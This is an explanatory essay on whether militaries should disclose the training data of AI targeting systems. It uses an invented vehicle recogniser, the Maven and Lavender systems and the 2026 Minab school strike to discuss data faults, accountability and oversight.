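# Disclosing the training data of military AI and the pressure of great-power technology races

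## What training data is and what disclosing it could mean

Training data is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning system learns, together with any labels people have attached to them. Armed forces use such systems to find vehicles and buildings in imagery, to propose targets and, in some weapons, to attack without further human action. Some researchers, campaigners and officials argue that militaries should disclose the data behind these systems. Their strongest argument is that a learned system follows its examples rather than rules a programmer wrote, so a gap in the examples can lead it to kill the wrong people. If the programme is secret, they argue, nobody independent can find the gap beforehand or prove afterwards that it existed. Opponents reply that an enemy could find the gap too. Their strongest argument is that China or Russia would learn from the data how to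 hide from a weapon or corrupt it, and would publish nothing in return. They argue that a state that gave away its lead might lose a war or fail to deter one, and that this would kill far more people than disclosure would have saved.

Both claims are current in Washington. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing there where critics gave that warning. On the other side, the Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* traces the Pentagon's interest in AI to competition with China, and to a lesser extent Russia, and to the fear that by falling behind the US would lose military advantages it has held since the Cold War. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* quotes a stronger claim from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, that the West has already lost deterrence against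 China because of too much regulation and bureaucracy. Much of the disagreement depends on which data and which readers each side has in mind.

### How a target recogniser comes out of data

In an invented example, an air force trains a recogniser on 100,000 labelled images so that its drones can recognise military vehicles from above. Of these images, 80% show desert in summer, 2% show snow, and the rest show other settings. Those shares were unplanned and reflect where the air force's drones had flown.

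*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace. The missile's recognition software learned from more than 800,000 image frames, which would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at the frame rates of computer video or cinema film. Wood, Robbins and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the crews of the vehicles it hits. The number of hours is weaker evidence than it seems, because, as they acknowledge, the developers probably chose still frames with care, and a thousand well-chosen stills can cover more situations than an hour of film of one road. But the published figure gives only the number of frames, not what they show.

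Afina and Grand-Clément's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, lists the stages in the life of a dataset, from collection to deletion. For the recogniser, collection means deciding what kind of images the air force needs, where to get them and by what method. Because real military examples are scarce, the air force can also generate images, for instance by simulation, though these may not reproduce the real world accurately. People then label the images by drawing a box around each vehicle and attaching a name, such as "tank" or "civilian lorry". If a labeller mistakes something else for a tank, the recogniser is trained to treat it as a tank. Cleaning removes duplicates, corrupt files and wrong labels. It also takes judgement, because a technician who discards every low-contrast picture may discard many of the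 pictures taken in snow.

The recogniser is then trained. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and it gives each image a score for every possible label. The training program measures how far those scores are from the label a person gave the image, averages that error over all the images, and adjusts the values slightly to lower the average. It repeats this many times. Because 80,000 of the 100,000 images show summer desert and 2,000 show snow, improving the scores on all the desert images lowers the average forty times as much as making the same improvement per image on all the snow images.

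The air force then measures the result on test data, which are examples it kept out of training. Suppose these are 10,000 images with the same mix as the training data. Only 200 of them show snow, so a recogniser that got every one of those wrong could still score 98%. Good testers go beyond a single score. Afina and Grand-Clément describe tests with inputs designed to fool the model, tests after each change to make sure that nothing has got worse, and evaluation on data from the conditions of actual use. The last kind matters most here, because performance in one place may not carry over to another. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a 2025 study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that nobody can assume a system fit for the desert will work as well in snow.

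Once the drones are flying, their cameras produce new footage. Analysts label some of it and add it to the collection, and engineers retrain the recogniser. Performance may change each time, which is why Persi Paoli and colleagues want continuous evaluation rather than one round of tests before purchase. A weapon's training data is therefore a series of versions, and a full disclosure made in March may be wrong about the recogniser in use by June.

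The air force may not hold the examples. Private companies do most of the developing and training of military AI, as Afina and Grand-Clément note, and some of them use data that they bought or gathered from open sources, whose origins are hard to trace. *Mind the Gap* (2024) examines a case in which militaries are even further removed from the original data, because they reuse commercial foundation models, large general-purpose models whose makers trained them partly on personal information. A force that buys a finished recogniser or adapts a foundation model could not publish the original examples unless it had asked for them in the contract.

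### Three kinds of data that people confuse

Operational data, a third kind, is whatever a system draws on while it is working, such as databases, imagery and sensor feeds. The recogniser uses the live camera picture and the air force's list of known military sites, against which it checks each sighting. It learned what a tank looks like from the 100,000 images, but its users learn from the list where the tanks are supposed to be. The list can go out of date even while the recogniser works perfectly.

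The argument over the Minab strike shows how easily people confuse training data with operational data. On 28 February 2026, as the United States opened its campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which relied on people familiar with a Pentagon investigation, reports nearly 200 deaths, including an estimated 120 children. US records still listed the site as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the US uses to develop targets. By that account, the error was an outdated entry in operational data. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

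Much of the public discussion has treated the strike as a failure of AI. Three senators, in a letter reported in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, named outdated geographical data as the problem but attributed it to an AI targeting platform. Two members of the House, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, demanded to know whether the military had acted on the "faulty advice of an AI chatbot". Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that, contrary to the first accounts, a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in the choice of target. If the Los Angeles Times' sources are right, the database would still have listed the school as a naval facility even if the Pentagon had published every image that any model was trained on.

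One cause of the confusion is that a single product can contain all of this at once. The US military plans strikes in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets or plans for people to decide on. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes it as one program that lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging and also takes in material from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Old database entries and the output of learned models reach the user through the same screen. Some of the staff seem to have misjudged the system. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that people at US Central Command expected Maven to notice old or conflicting intelligence, which it did not do. The same report found no evidence that Maven had malfunctioned, and Palantir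 said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

The other cause is that the same file can be both operational data and training data. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli targeting system known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, as essentially a database of people. It gives each person a risk score based on such things as phone-call patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. The phone records of someone the software is currently scoring are operational data. If the software learned its scoring from the records of people analysts had already marked as militants, those records are training data, and the same person could appear in both. A demand to "release Lavender's data" could mean either the training data, which would show how the system came to associate a habit with militancy, or the operational data, which would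 show why it flagged a particular man.

### What to show, and to whom

A military that discloses training data has to decide how much to show and to whom, and people who argue for or against disclosure often specify neither. It could show anything from the bare fact that a dataset exists to every image in it. A datasheet, which falls between these extremes, is a standard document that describes a dataset's sources, contents, labelling, gaps and intended uses. Much of it records provenance, meaning where the data came from, who collected and labelled it, and how it has been changed since. Afina and Grand-Clément list questions that would serve as headings, including why the data was collected, who has processed it and how, whether anyone has sold it and on what terms, which country's law applies, and whether it has already been used to train other models.

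The table shows both choices for the vehicle recogniser. The last column gives one possible policy, between the most open and the most closed.

| What the air force shows | What that is for the recogniser | Who sees it under this policy |
|---|---|---|
| That the dataset exists | "We have trained a vehicle recogniser on labelled aerial images" | Everyone, rivals included |
| A summary | 100,000 images from the air force's own drones, labelled by a contractor | Everyone, rivals included |
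| A datasheet | Cameras, dates, labelling rules, later changes, intended uses, and a warning that snow is scarce | Operators, cleared auditors, legislators in closed session, close allies |
| Statistics | 80% summer desert, 2% snow, and counts for each type of vehicle | Operators, cleared auditors, allies who will fly the drones |
| Samples | 500 images with their labels | Cleared auditors, legislators' cleared staff |
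| Everything | All 100,000 images, with labels and a log of changes | Cleared auditors, at a secure site |

The rows are ordered by the amount of material disclosed, which is a poor guide to sensitivity. A rival might learn very little from five hundred pictures of lorries in the desert, but could learn from the single line "2% snow" that the recogniser is likely to be weak in snow. An operator about to fly in a northern winter needs that line more than anyone, so the figure with the most safety value inside the air force may also be the most useful one to its enemies. Results on the test data raise the same difficulty and need a separate decision, since a force could publish its scores and withhold its images, or the reverse.

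Disclosures also differ in who receives them. Rivals can read anything made public, and governments can also share information with them confidentially. Legislators are outsiders to the armed forces even when they hold clearances, and they do not always get the information they seek. MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms* reported that in July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of its agreements to run companies' AI on classified networks, beyond a clause permitting "all lawful operational use". She was asking for the contracts, and training data is further out of Congress's reach. The three senators who wrote about Minab wanted unrestricted access for inspectors general, who are officials inside the government with the power to audit it, and a fuller public account of what they find.

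### Internal and external transparency

The main divide among these readers is between people inside the military and people outside it. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, calls openness towards a military's own people internal transparency. It lets operators and commanders know what can be known about how a system works. External transparency is openness towards anyone outside the military, such as allies, rivals, researchers or the public. In the table, operators and the air force's own auditors are internal readers, and everyone else is external.

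Many governments that promise transparency mean only internal transparency. Marijan's main example is the US-led Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 54 states had endorsed when she wrote. It calls for data sources that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", a standard an air force could meet while telling its own parliament nothing. National data strategies are similar. Afina and Grand-Clément list the principles of the Canadian, Dutch, British and American strategies, and none of these principles promises anything to outsiders. The American strategy, for example, calls for data to be visible, accessible and understandable, but "visible" means that users inside the defence department can locate the data they need.

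Internal transparency is still worth having, and militaries do not get it just by keeping information from outsiders. The government that chose the target had held the analyst's remark about Minab for years. An internal reader also does not need every detail. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was content with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that he wanted to follow the parts of the process that mattered to him without knowing what each artificial neuron did. That may be enough for a commander about to use a system, though an investigator after a wrongful strike will want more.

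Some proposals fall between the two. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggested that states negotiating over autonomous weapons exchange information on their standards and procedures for deploying weapons, and on the kind of human control they keep. Marijan observes that a state that did this would give outsiders some view of its internal transparency. The air force in the example could tell other governments that it requires a datasheet for every recogniser, and how its auditors check them, without sharing the datasheets themselves.

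Rivals are the external readers who cause problems, and two terms from international relations describe why. An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military power in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. Two states that both buy more drones, each for its own reasons, are not in an arms race. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe and arm in turn. For example, a recogniser that an air force built to guard its own border would also find the neighbour's tanks on the neighbour's side. The neighbour cannot tell from outside which use the air force intends.

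Either idea can support openness or secrecy. Marijan thinks that secrecy makes the problem worse, since states that cannot see what others are doing grow suspicious and may develop their own systems in secret. She also accepts that too much openness about how a system works could show an attacker where to poison its data by planting false or harmful examples for it to learn from. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that talk of a race can do harm even if there is no race, because forces afraid of falling behind may adopt AI before testing it properly.

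## How faults in data lead to mistaken targets

The air force in the example could test its vehicle recogniser, get a score of 98% and never learn that it fails in snow, because the test images came from the same flights as the training images and also show no snow. A datasheet is enough to reveal some other faults, but others show up only when someone looks at the images.

### Conditions the examples left out

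A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. During training, the recogniser learns whatever pixel patterns separate tanks from lorries in the available pictures. If the pictures come from a summer desert, one of those patterns may be a hard-edged shadow on pale sand. A person would not count the shadow as part of the tank, but nothing in the examples forces the recogniser to separate the two. On snow under a cloudy sky, the shadow disappears and the recogniser's score depends on whatever other patterns it learned.

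Image recognisers usually turn their raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the available labels. They do this even for an image unlike anything in their training data, so such an image can still be labelled "tank" at 90%. That percentage reflects how well the image matches "tank" compared with the other labels. It indicates how often the recogniser is right only if testers have checked the percentages against actual results in similar conditions.

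In December 2021, Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One, a defence news site, on a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson had described. Developers had trained a target-recognition algorithm on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then ran it on data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the algorithm was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. He blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the experiment can't show which change caused the errors, and one official's rough figure is weak evidence for a general rate. But an operator who saw only the confidence figure would have badly overrated the system.

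Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow. Too few snowy examples in the training data could explain the drop, but so could the snow itself, which hides objects and would hurt a well-trained system too. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they can't see Maven's training data.

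Both measurements date from before the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System central to its operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* describes software that combines more than 150 data inputs. It reports that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to finish in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. These figures measure speed and don't show whether the software now recognises a tank in snow.

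A reader of the recogniser's datasheet could spot this kind of fault early if the air force had recorded the conditions in which the images were taken. In the Air Force experiment, a datasheet entry reading "single sensor, oblique angle" would have warned whoever connected the second sensor. To judge how much trouble to expect, the reader would also need test results broken down by condition. Someone who saw only the public summary, "100,000 images from the air force's own drones", would have no reason to worry about snow or angle.

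### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a correctly measured accuracy score does not account for how rare real targets are. Suppose the recogniser scans 10,000 vehicles on a region's roads, 100 of them military. In desert conditions it detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. In snow it detects 60% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | Desert | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged (of 100) | 90 | 60 |
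| Military vehicles missed | 10 | 40 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (of 9,900) | 99 | 495 |
| All alerts | 189 | 555 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 48% | 11% |

If about 1% of vehicles are military, a recogniser with 90% detection and 1% false alarms is wrong slightly more often than it is right when it raises an alert, because 1% of the many civilian vehicles is more than 90% of the few military ones. If *r* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

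The value of *r* matters as much as the quality of the software. If the same recogniser flew in desert conditions over a front line where half the vehicles were military, it would flag 4,500 of 5,000 targets and 50 of 5,000 civilian vehicles, so about 99% of its alerts would be right. Over the original roads, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand for 90% of its alerts to be right. If a force tests a system on a battlefield and then uses it over a city, the alerts may become much less reliable even though the software is the same.

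Having a person check each alert helps, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose an analyst reviewing the alerts from snow rejects 90% of the false ones and keeps every true one. About 50 civilian vehicles would remain alongside 60 military ones, so nearly half of the approved targets would be civilian. This assumes that the analyst judges each picture afresh, which may not happen if the screen already shows "tank, 90%".

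This calculation requires the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, both measured in the relevant conditions, and an estimate of the traffic where the drones will fly. The rates belong in the test results. The traffic estimate comes from intelligence about the place, so an outsider with every training image and test score would still lack it. The published Maven figures are not enough for the calculation. "Identifies a tank correctly 60% of the time" is at best a detection rate, and without a false-alarm rate nobody can work out how many lorries the system misidentified as tanks.

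### Wrong labels

Training also relies on people labelling images correctly. If tired labellers occasionally call a lorry a tank at random, the harm is limited, because most similar lorries are still labelled correctly and outweigh the errors in training. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the contractor's staff label every flatbed lorry carrying long pipes as a rocket launcher, the recogniser will learn to identify such lorries as rocket launchers. If the same staff labelled the test images, the recogniser will score well for repeating their mistake, and retesting it on the same images will not reveal the error.

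To catch labelling errors, someone who knows what was really there has to check the images against their labels. A datasheet may record how often two labellers disagreed about the same picture. Frequent disagreement is a useful warning sign, but labellers who follow the same wrong rule will agree.

A random sample can easily miss rare labelling errors. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 images show pipe lorries wrongly labelled "rocket launcher", and an auditor draws 500 images at random. The chance that the sample includes any of the 50 is about 22%, so legislators' staff who received such a sample would probably see nothing wrong. Asking for every image labelled "rocket launcher" would work much better, but the auditor would need access to the whole labelled collection or a military willing to search it on request.

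### Labels that stand in for something else

A labeller can see whether a vehicle has a gun turret, but nobody can see from a list of phone calls whether a man is a fighter. A system that looks for fighters in such records has to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the military wants to know, and an analyst has to judge which label to apply.

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people using data such as their calls and changes of address. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. One source who had worked with the data science team said it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely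 and included civil defence workers in the training data. The source thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians when the army applied it to the general population.

If the examples labelled "operative" include rescue workers, training adjusts the software so that the habits of rescue workers raise a person's score, and it then gives high scores to other people who live like rescue workers. The officers said that the people Lavender wrongly flagged included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. Changing address often is also a weak sign that someone is an operative, at least in a war, because people whose homes have been bombed move too.

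According to the same officers, army staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the people marked and judged about 90% of the markings correct. The army then approved the use of Lavender's lists, and analysts often spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Unlike Maven's 60%, the 90% is the share of marked people whom the checkers judged to be operatives, so it already accounts for fighters being rare. But it depends on how the checkers defined an operative. If they used the loose definition behind the training labels, they may have counted the marking of a civil defence worker as correct.

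The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that a target is lawful. The officers are anonymous and no court has tested their account, but there were six of them, and the detail about civil defence workers came from someone with direct knowledge of the training. The denial is also consistent with a database that ranks people and that hurried analysts treat as a list of targets.

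An auditor could settle much of this with a few hundred labelled records and the written rule for who counted as an operative. A military lawyer could tell from the rule alone whether civil defence workers were in the training data, and an army could publish the rule without naming anybody. But the records contain private details about people, most of whom have no say in whether they are released, and publishing them could get some of those people killed.

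### An out-of-date target record: the Minab school

The Minab strike was a failure of operational data, and no fault in anyone's training images is known to have played a part.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times's "kill chain" article. Death counts have changed since the first weeks. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and some later reports came close to 200. The Los Angeles Times now gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. In late November, ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE, listed 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found in July that no complete list was available, and attributed this partly to the Pentagon's silence and partly to the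 Iranian government's political use of the attack.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, and Semafor noted that Reuters had found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

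The analyst's 2019 note never reached MIDB, the target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody changed its entry.

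Old pictures made things worse, but they can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, two years after the walls went up. If both accounts are right, the evidence was probably visible in the old pictures, and the planners missed it or had no reason to look for it. Semafor's sources said that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

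The pace of planning left little room for such a comparison. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and the officials who described the investigation to the Los Angeles Times said that this squeezed the time for finalising targets. The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Several checks that might have caught the error either did not happen or may not have happened:

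- **Target vetting.** This is an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.
- **Image comparison.** Reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare satellite pictures over time. Semafor could not establish whether anyone did.
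- **Civilian harm review.** Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams looked at the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, and the one at US Central Command had gone from ten people to one. Commanders had also chosen not to involve them. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

The investigators could not establish why some staff at Central Command expected Maven to catch stale intelligence. Palantir said it was responsible neither for the data nor for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven, but said users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contract says. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons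 to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. So the check that staff had imagined was feasible, although nobody has shown it would have caught this entry.

The sources disagree about how far to blame AI. Semafor's sources in March said that people were at fault, and that software able to search widely would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes. These accounts can be reconciled. People made the original error and left it uncorrected for years, and then having capable software seems to have led other people to check less. A better tool would have helped if it had looked for the error, but one that users wrongly believed was looking may have been worse than none.

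Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its own intelligence. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report.

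Publishing the training images, datasheets and test scores for Maven's recognisers would have done little to expose the old entry. Publishing the target list would have exposed it, because residents of Minab could have pointed out the school. But Iran could have used the same list to decide what to move and what to defend, and it is hard to imagine any armed force releasing it before an attack.

Some narrower disclosures might have worked, mostly inside the military. Planners could have seen beside each target the date when somebody last confirmed it and the age of the pictures used, which would have applied provenance to operational data. A plain statement telling every user what Maven does not check would have corrected the belief that it checked for stale entries. Legislators could have received statistics on how many entries had gone unchecked for five years, without learning where any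 target was. However, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already found part of the problem in 2020, when it reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system, and the replacement is still late.

The Pentagon has not released its own account of the strike. According to Amnesty International USA, the White House said on 10 March that the Pentagon would publish a full report. Lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that the command has held it since, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. That month a group of senators, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), asked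 for the complete investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July, but received neither by that date.

In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth was asked about the families on 20 October. In a clip that the journalist Aaron Rupar posted, he replied that the investigation was ongoing and that "when it's time to release it, we will" (Rupar (2026)).

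On 27 November, after the elections of 3 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its findings and that Washington had not acknowledged responsibility. Yet the head of Central Command had linked the impact to a US attack in testimony to the House in May. Congress is still negotiating over bills that would force the release of such reports. Until a report is released, most of what the public knows about the unread note, the old pictures and the reliance on Maven comes from officials who asked reporters not to name them.

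## The arguments for disclosure and who would need to see the data

Campaigners for openness about military AI usually ask for much less than the publication of training sets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, calls for immediate transparency about AI's role in the use of force and its effects on civilians. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks for openness about the categories, sources and uses of data. Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026) calls for the Pentagon to publish unclassified summaries of the AI it uses. Five arguments support requests like these. The table shows the smallest group that would need to see the data to satisfy each argument.

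| Argument | Smallest audience | What they need | What has to be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Reviewing lawyers, testers, commanders | Datasheet, labelling rules, test results by condition | Nothing |
| Accountability after a strike | An investigator independent of the command | The data and software versions in use that day | The findings |
| Democratic control | Legislators, their cleared staff, auditors | Lists of systems, contracts, test results, datasheets | A summary |
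| Rights of people in the data | Those people, and a regulator with access to the records | Sources, categories and uses of personal data | Sources, categories and uses |
| Confidence between states | Other governments, including rivals | Testing standards and limits on use | Nothing, if governments exchange it privately |

### Lawful use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons legal review. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its armed forces review new weapons under their own rules.

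The argument for showing data to the reviewers starts from the law of war, which forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. To obey that rule, an attacker must be able to foresee with reasonable confidence how a weapon will behave. Human Rights Watch concludes that when testing of AI lags behind its adoption, both the legal review and the commander's decision rest on inadequate information.

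A state could answer this point about testing by arguing that good tests make the training data irrelevant. For the vehicle recogniser, a lawyer would learn more from results on a thousand new images of snow than from the entire training set. But testers cover only the conditions they think of, and a datasheet listing 2% snow images would show them that snow needs testing. Tests are less able to replace disclosure of the labels. A test that reuses a loose definition, such as the one alleged in Lavender's training data, cannot expose it, so the lawyer has to read the labelling rule.

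A review can limit how a system is used. With the datasheet, a lawyer could approve the recogniser for summer desert and forbid its use in snow until it has been tested there. Marijan proposes internal steps to keep such limits up to date. Developers would record the data they used, the environments they considered and the tricks an enemy might try. A system that had worked in Ukraine would need a new certificate before use in a desert. After deployment, a dedicated team would track its performance, and operators would learn how the screen can steer them towards a conclusion.

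Retraining makes it unclear how long a review stays valid. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for review after model updates but does not define which updates are substantial enough to need one. An air force that retrained its recogniser every month could treat each change as too small to need review.

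Article 36 does not require a state to publish a review, or even to confirm that one took place, and states seldom do. States have a reason for this secrecy, because a thorough review would list the conditions in which a weapon fails, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether the lawyer saw a datasheet. It is also unsettled whether software that only proposes targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare, so a state might not review a system like Lavender at all. A government could answer some of these doubts by publishing the questions its reviewers must ask about a learned system and the kinds of software it reviews, while keeping the answers secret. The argument from lawful use requires disclosure only to the lawyers, the testers and the commander, and the commander may need only the resulting limits on use.

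### Accountability after a strike

After a wrongful strike, someone has to establish whether the software failed, an operator ignored a warning or a commander used the system outside its limits. Marijan argues that this requires some ability to explain the system's behaviour, because otherwise nobody can tell a malfunction from a human decision that may have been a war crime. Human Rights Watch adds that victims have a right to a remedy, which is hard to obtain if nobody can reconstruct what happened.

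Training data is only part of what an investigator would need. Human Rights Watch lists several sources of opacity: reasoning that no human can read, ignorance of what data went into a system, unexpected interaction between components, official and commercial secrecy, and a lack of documents, time or training. Access to the training data would remove the ignorance about data and some of the secrecy. In the Minab case it would have removed neither, because the fault lay in a target record.

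The investigator also needs the version of the data in use on the day of the strike, since retraining may have changed it. Afina and Grand-Clément's list of data practices includes both archiving, which keeps old data for compliance and later reference, and deletion, which privacy law may require. An army that promptly deletes the phone records it trained on protects the people in them, but it may also destroy the evidence of why its software marked one of them as a fighter. A sealed copy, open only to investigators, would preserve the evidence but protect privacy less than deletion.

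The relatives of the dead need to know what went wrong and who was responsible, and an investigator can tell them without handing over the images. But the investigator's employer may withhold the answer, as the Pentagon has with Minab. Toh and Ayoub note that American courts almost never examine the conduct of war, and that civilian victims of US military action must rely on ad hoc compensation. This is a good reason to publish findings and to appoint investigators whom the defence ministry cannot overrule, but a weaker reason to publish datasets, because a government willing to suppress a report could also withhold the data.

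### Democratic control of spending and force

Legislators fund military AI and, in many countries, have a say in when the armed forces fight. In their work for the Brennan Center, Toh and Ayoub argue that legislators can do neither job well if the only people who know whether a system works are those who want to buy or sell it. Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former White House lawyer, warned that using AI that nobody can explain in secret national security decisions creates a "double black box". Toh and Ayoub add a third box, the commercial secrecy of the companies that build the systems.

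The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times its original budget. Toh and Ayoub describe another expensive programme, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers that depends partly on AI. The Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for it. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the headset in battle. At a hearing in 2023, a congressman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. An auditor and a legislator exposed the problem without the public needing to see the software, but by then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion.

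Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026 that US rules required agencies to keep an inventory of high-impact uses of AI but did not require them to give it to Congress. They want the White House to require unclassified summaries of those systems, with links to the purchasing records and an account of how officials managed the risks. They also want the Pentagon's main testing office, whose staff Defense Secretary Hegseth has halved, to stay independent and keep publishing annual reports. They recommend that Congress set up an in-house centre of technical experts, because lawmakers without one depend on advice from industry.

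Most of these arguments require disclosure only to legislators, cleared staff and auditors. But voters cannot press a representative about a system they have never heard of, and a committee that hears everything in closed session can approve a bad programme without anyone outside noticing. Addressing these two problems requires publication, though a paragraph on each system would be enough. It could cover what the system does, who built it, whether testers independent of the maker have examined it and whether its training data included personal records.

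### People whose data a military has used

Privacy International begins its argument with people who never chose to take part in military AI, warning that "anyone's personal data may end up building a lethal algorithm". Armed forces now train and run systems on records that people created for other purposes, such as social media posts and phone locations. People who do not know about this cannot object. Privacy is a human right, and a state that interferes with it must show that the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

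Its briefing cites Ukraine's use of Clearview AI, a company that collects faces from social media, to identify Russian soldiers. Toh and Ayoub describe an earlier American programme, SKYNET, which looked for terrorism suspects in phone metadata from Pakistan. It misidentified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because his job regularly took him to areas of known terrorist activity. The US government put him on a watch list.

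Privacy International wants states to stop using national security as a blanket excuse and to justify all data processing for autonomous weapons to an independent overseer. It also wants strict limits on which data they may use, especially data from social media and commercial collectors. Human Rights Watch goes further for systems that contribute to the use of force, asking states to bar data gathered in breach of human rights. It also wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until this and other safeguards are in place. Afina and Grand-Clément read the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, as requiring governments that restrict people's rights under it for defence to justify each restriction as necessary and proportionate.

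Personal data is at the core of software that scores people, but Privacy International overstates the argument when it says the same of autonomous weapons in general. An anti-tank missile trained on pictures of tanks may contain hardly any personal data, and its makers owe an explanation for other reasons.

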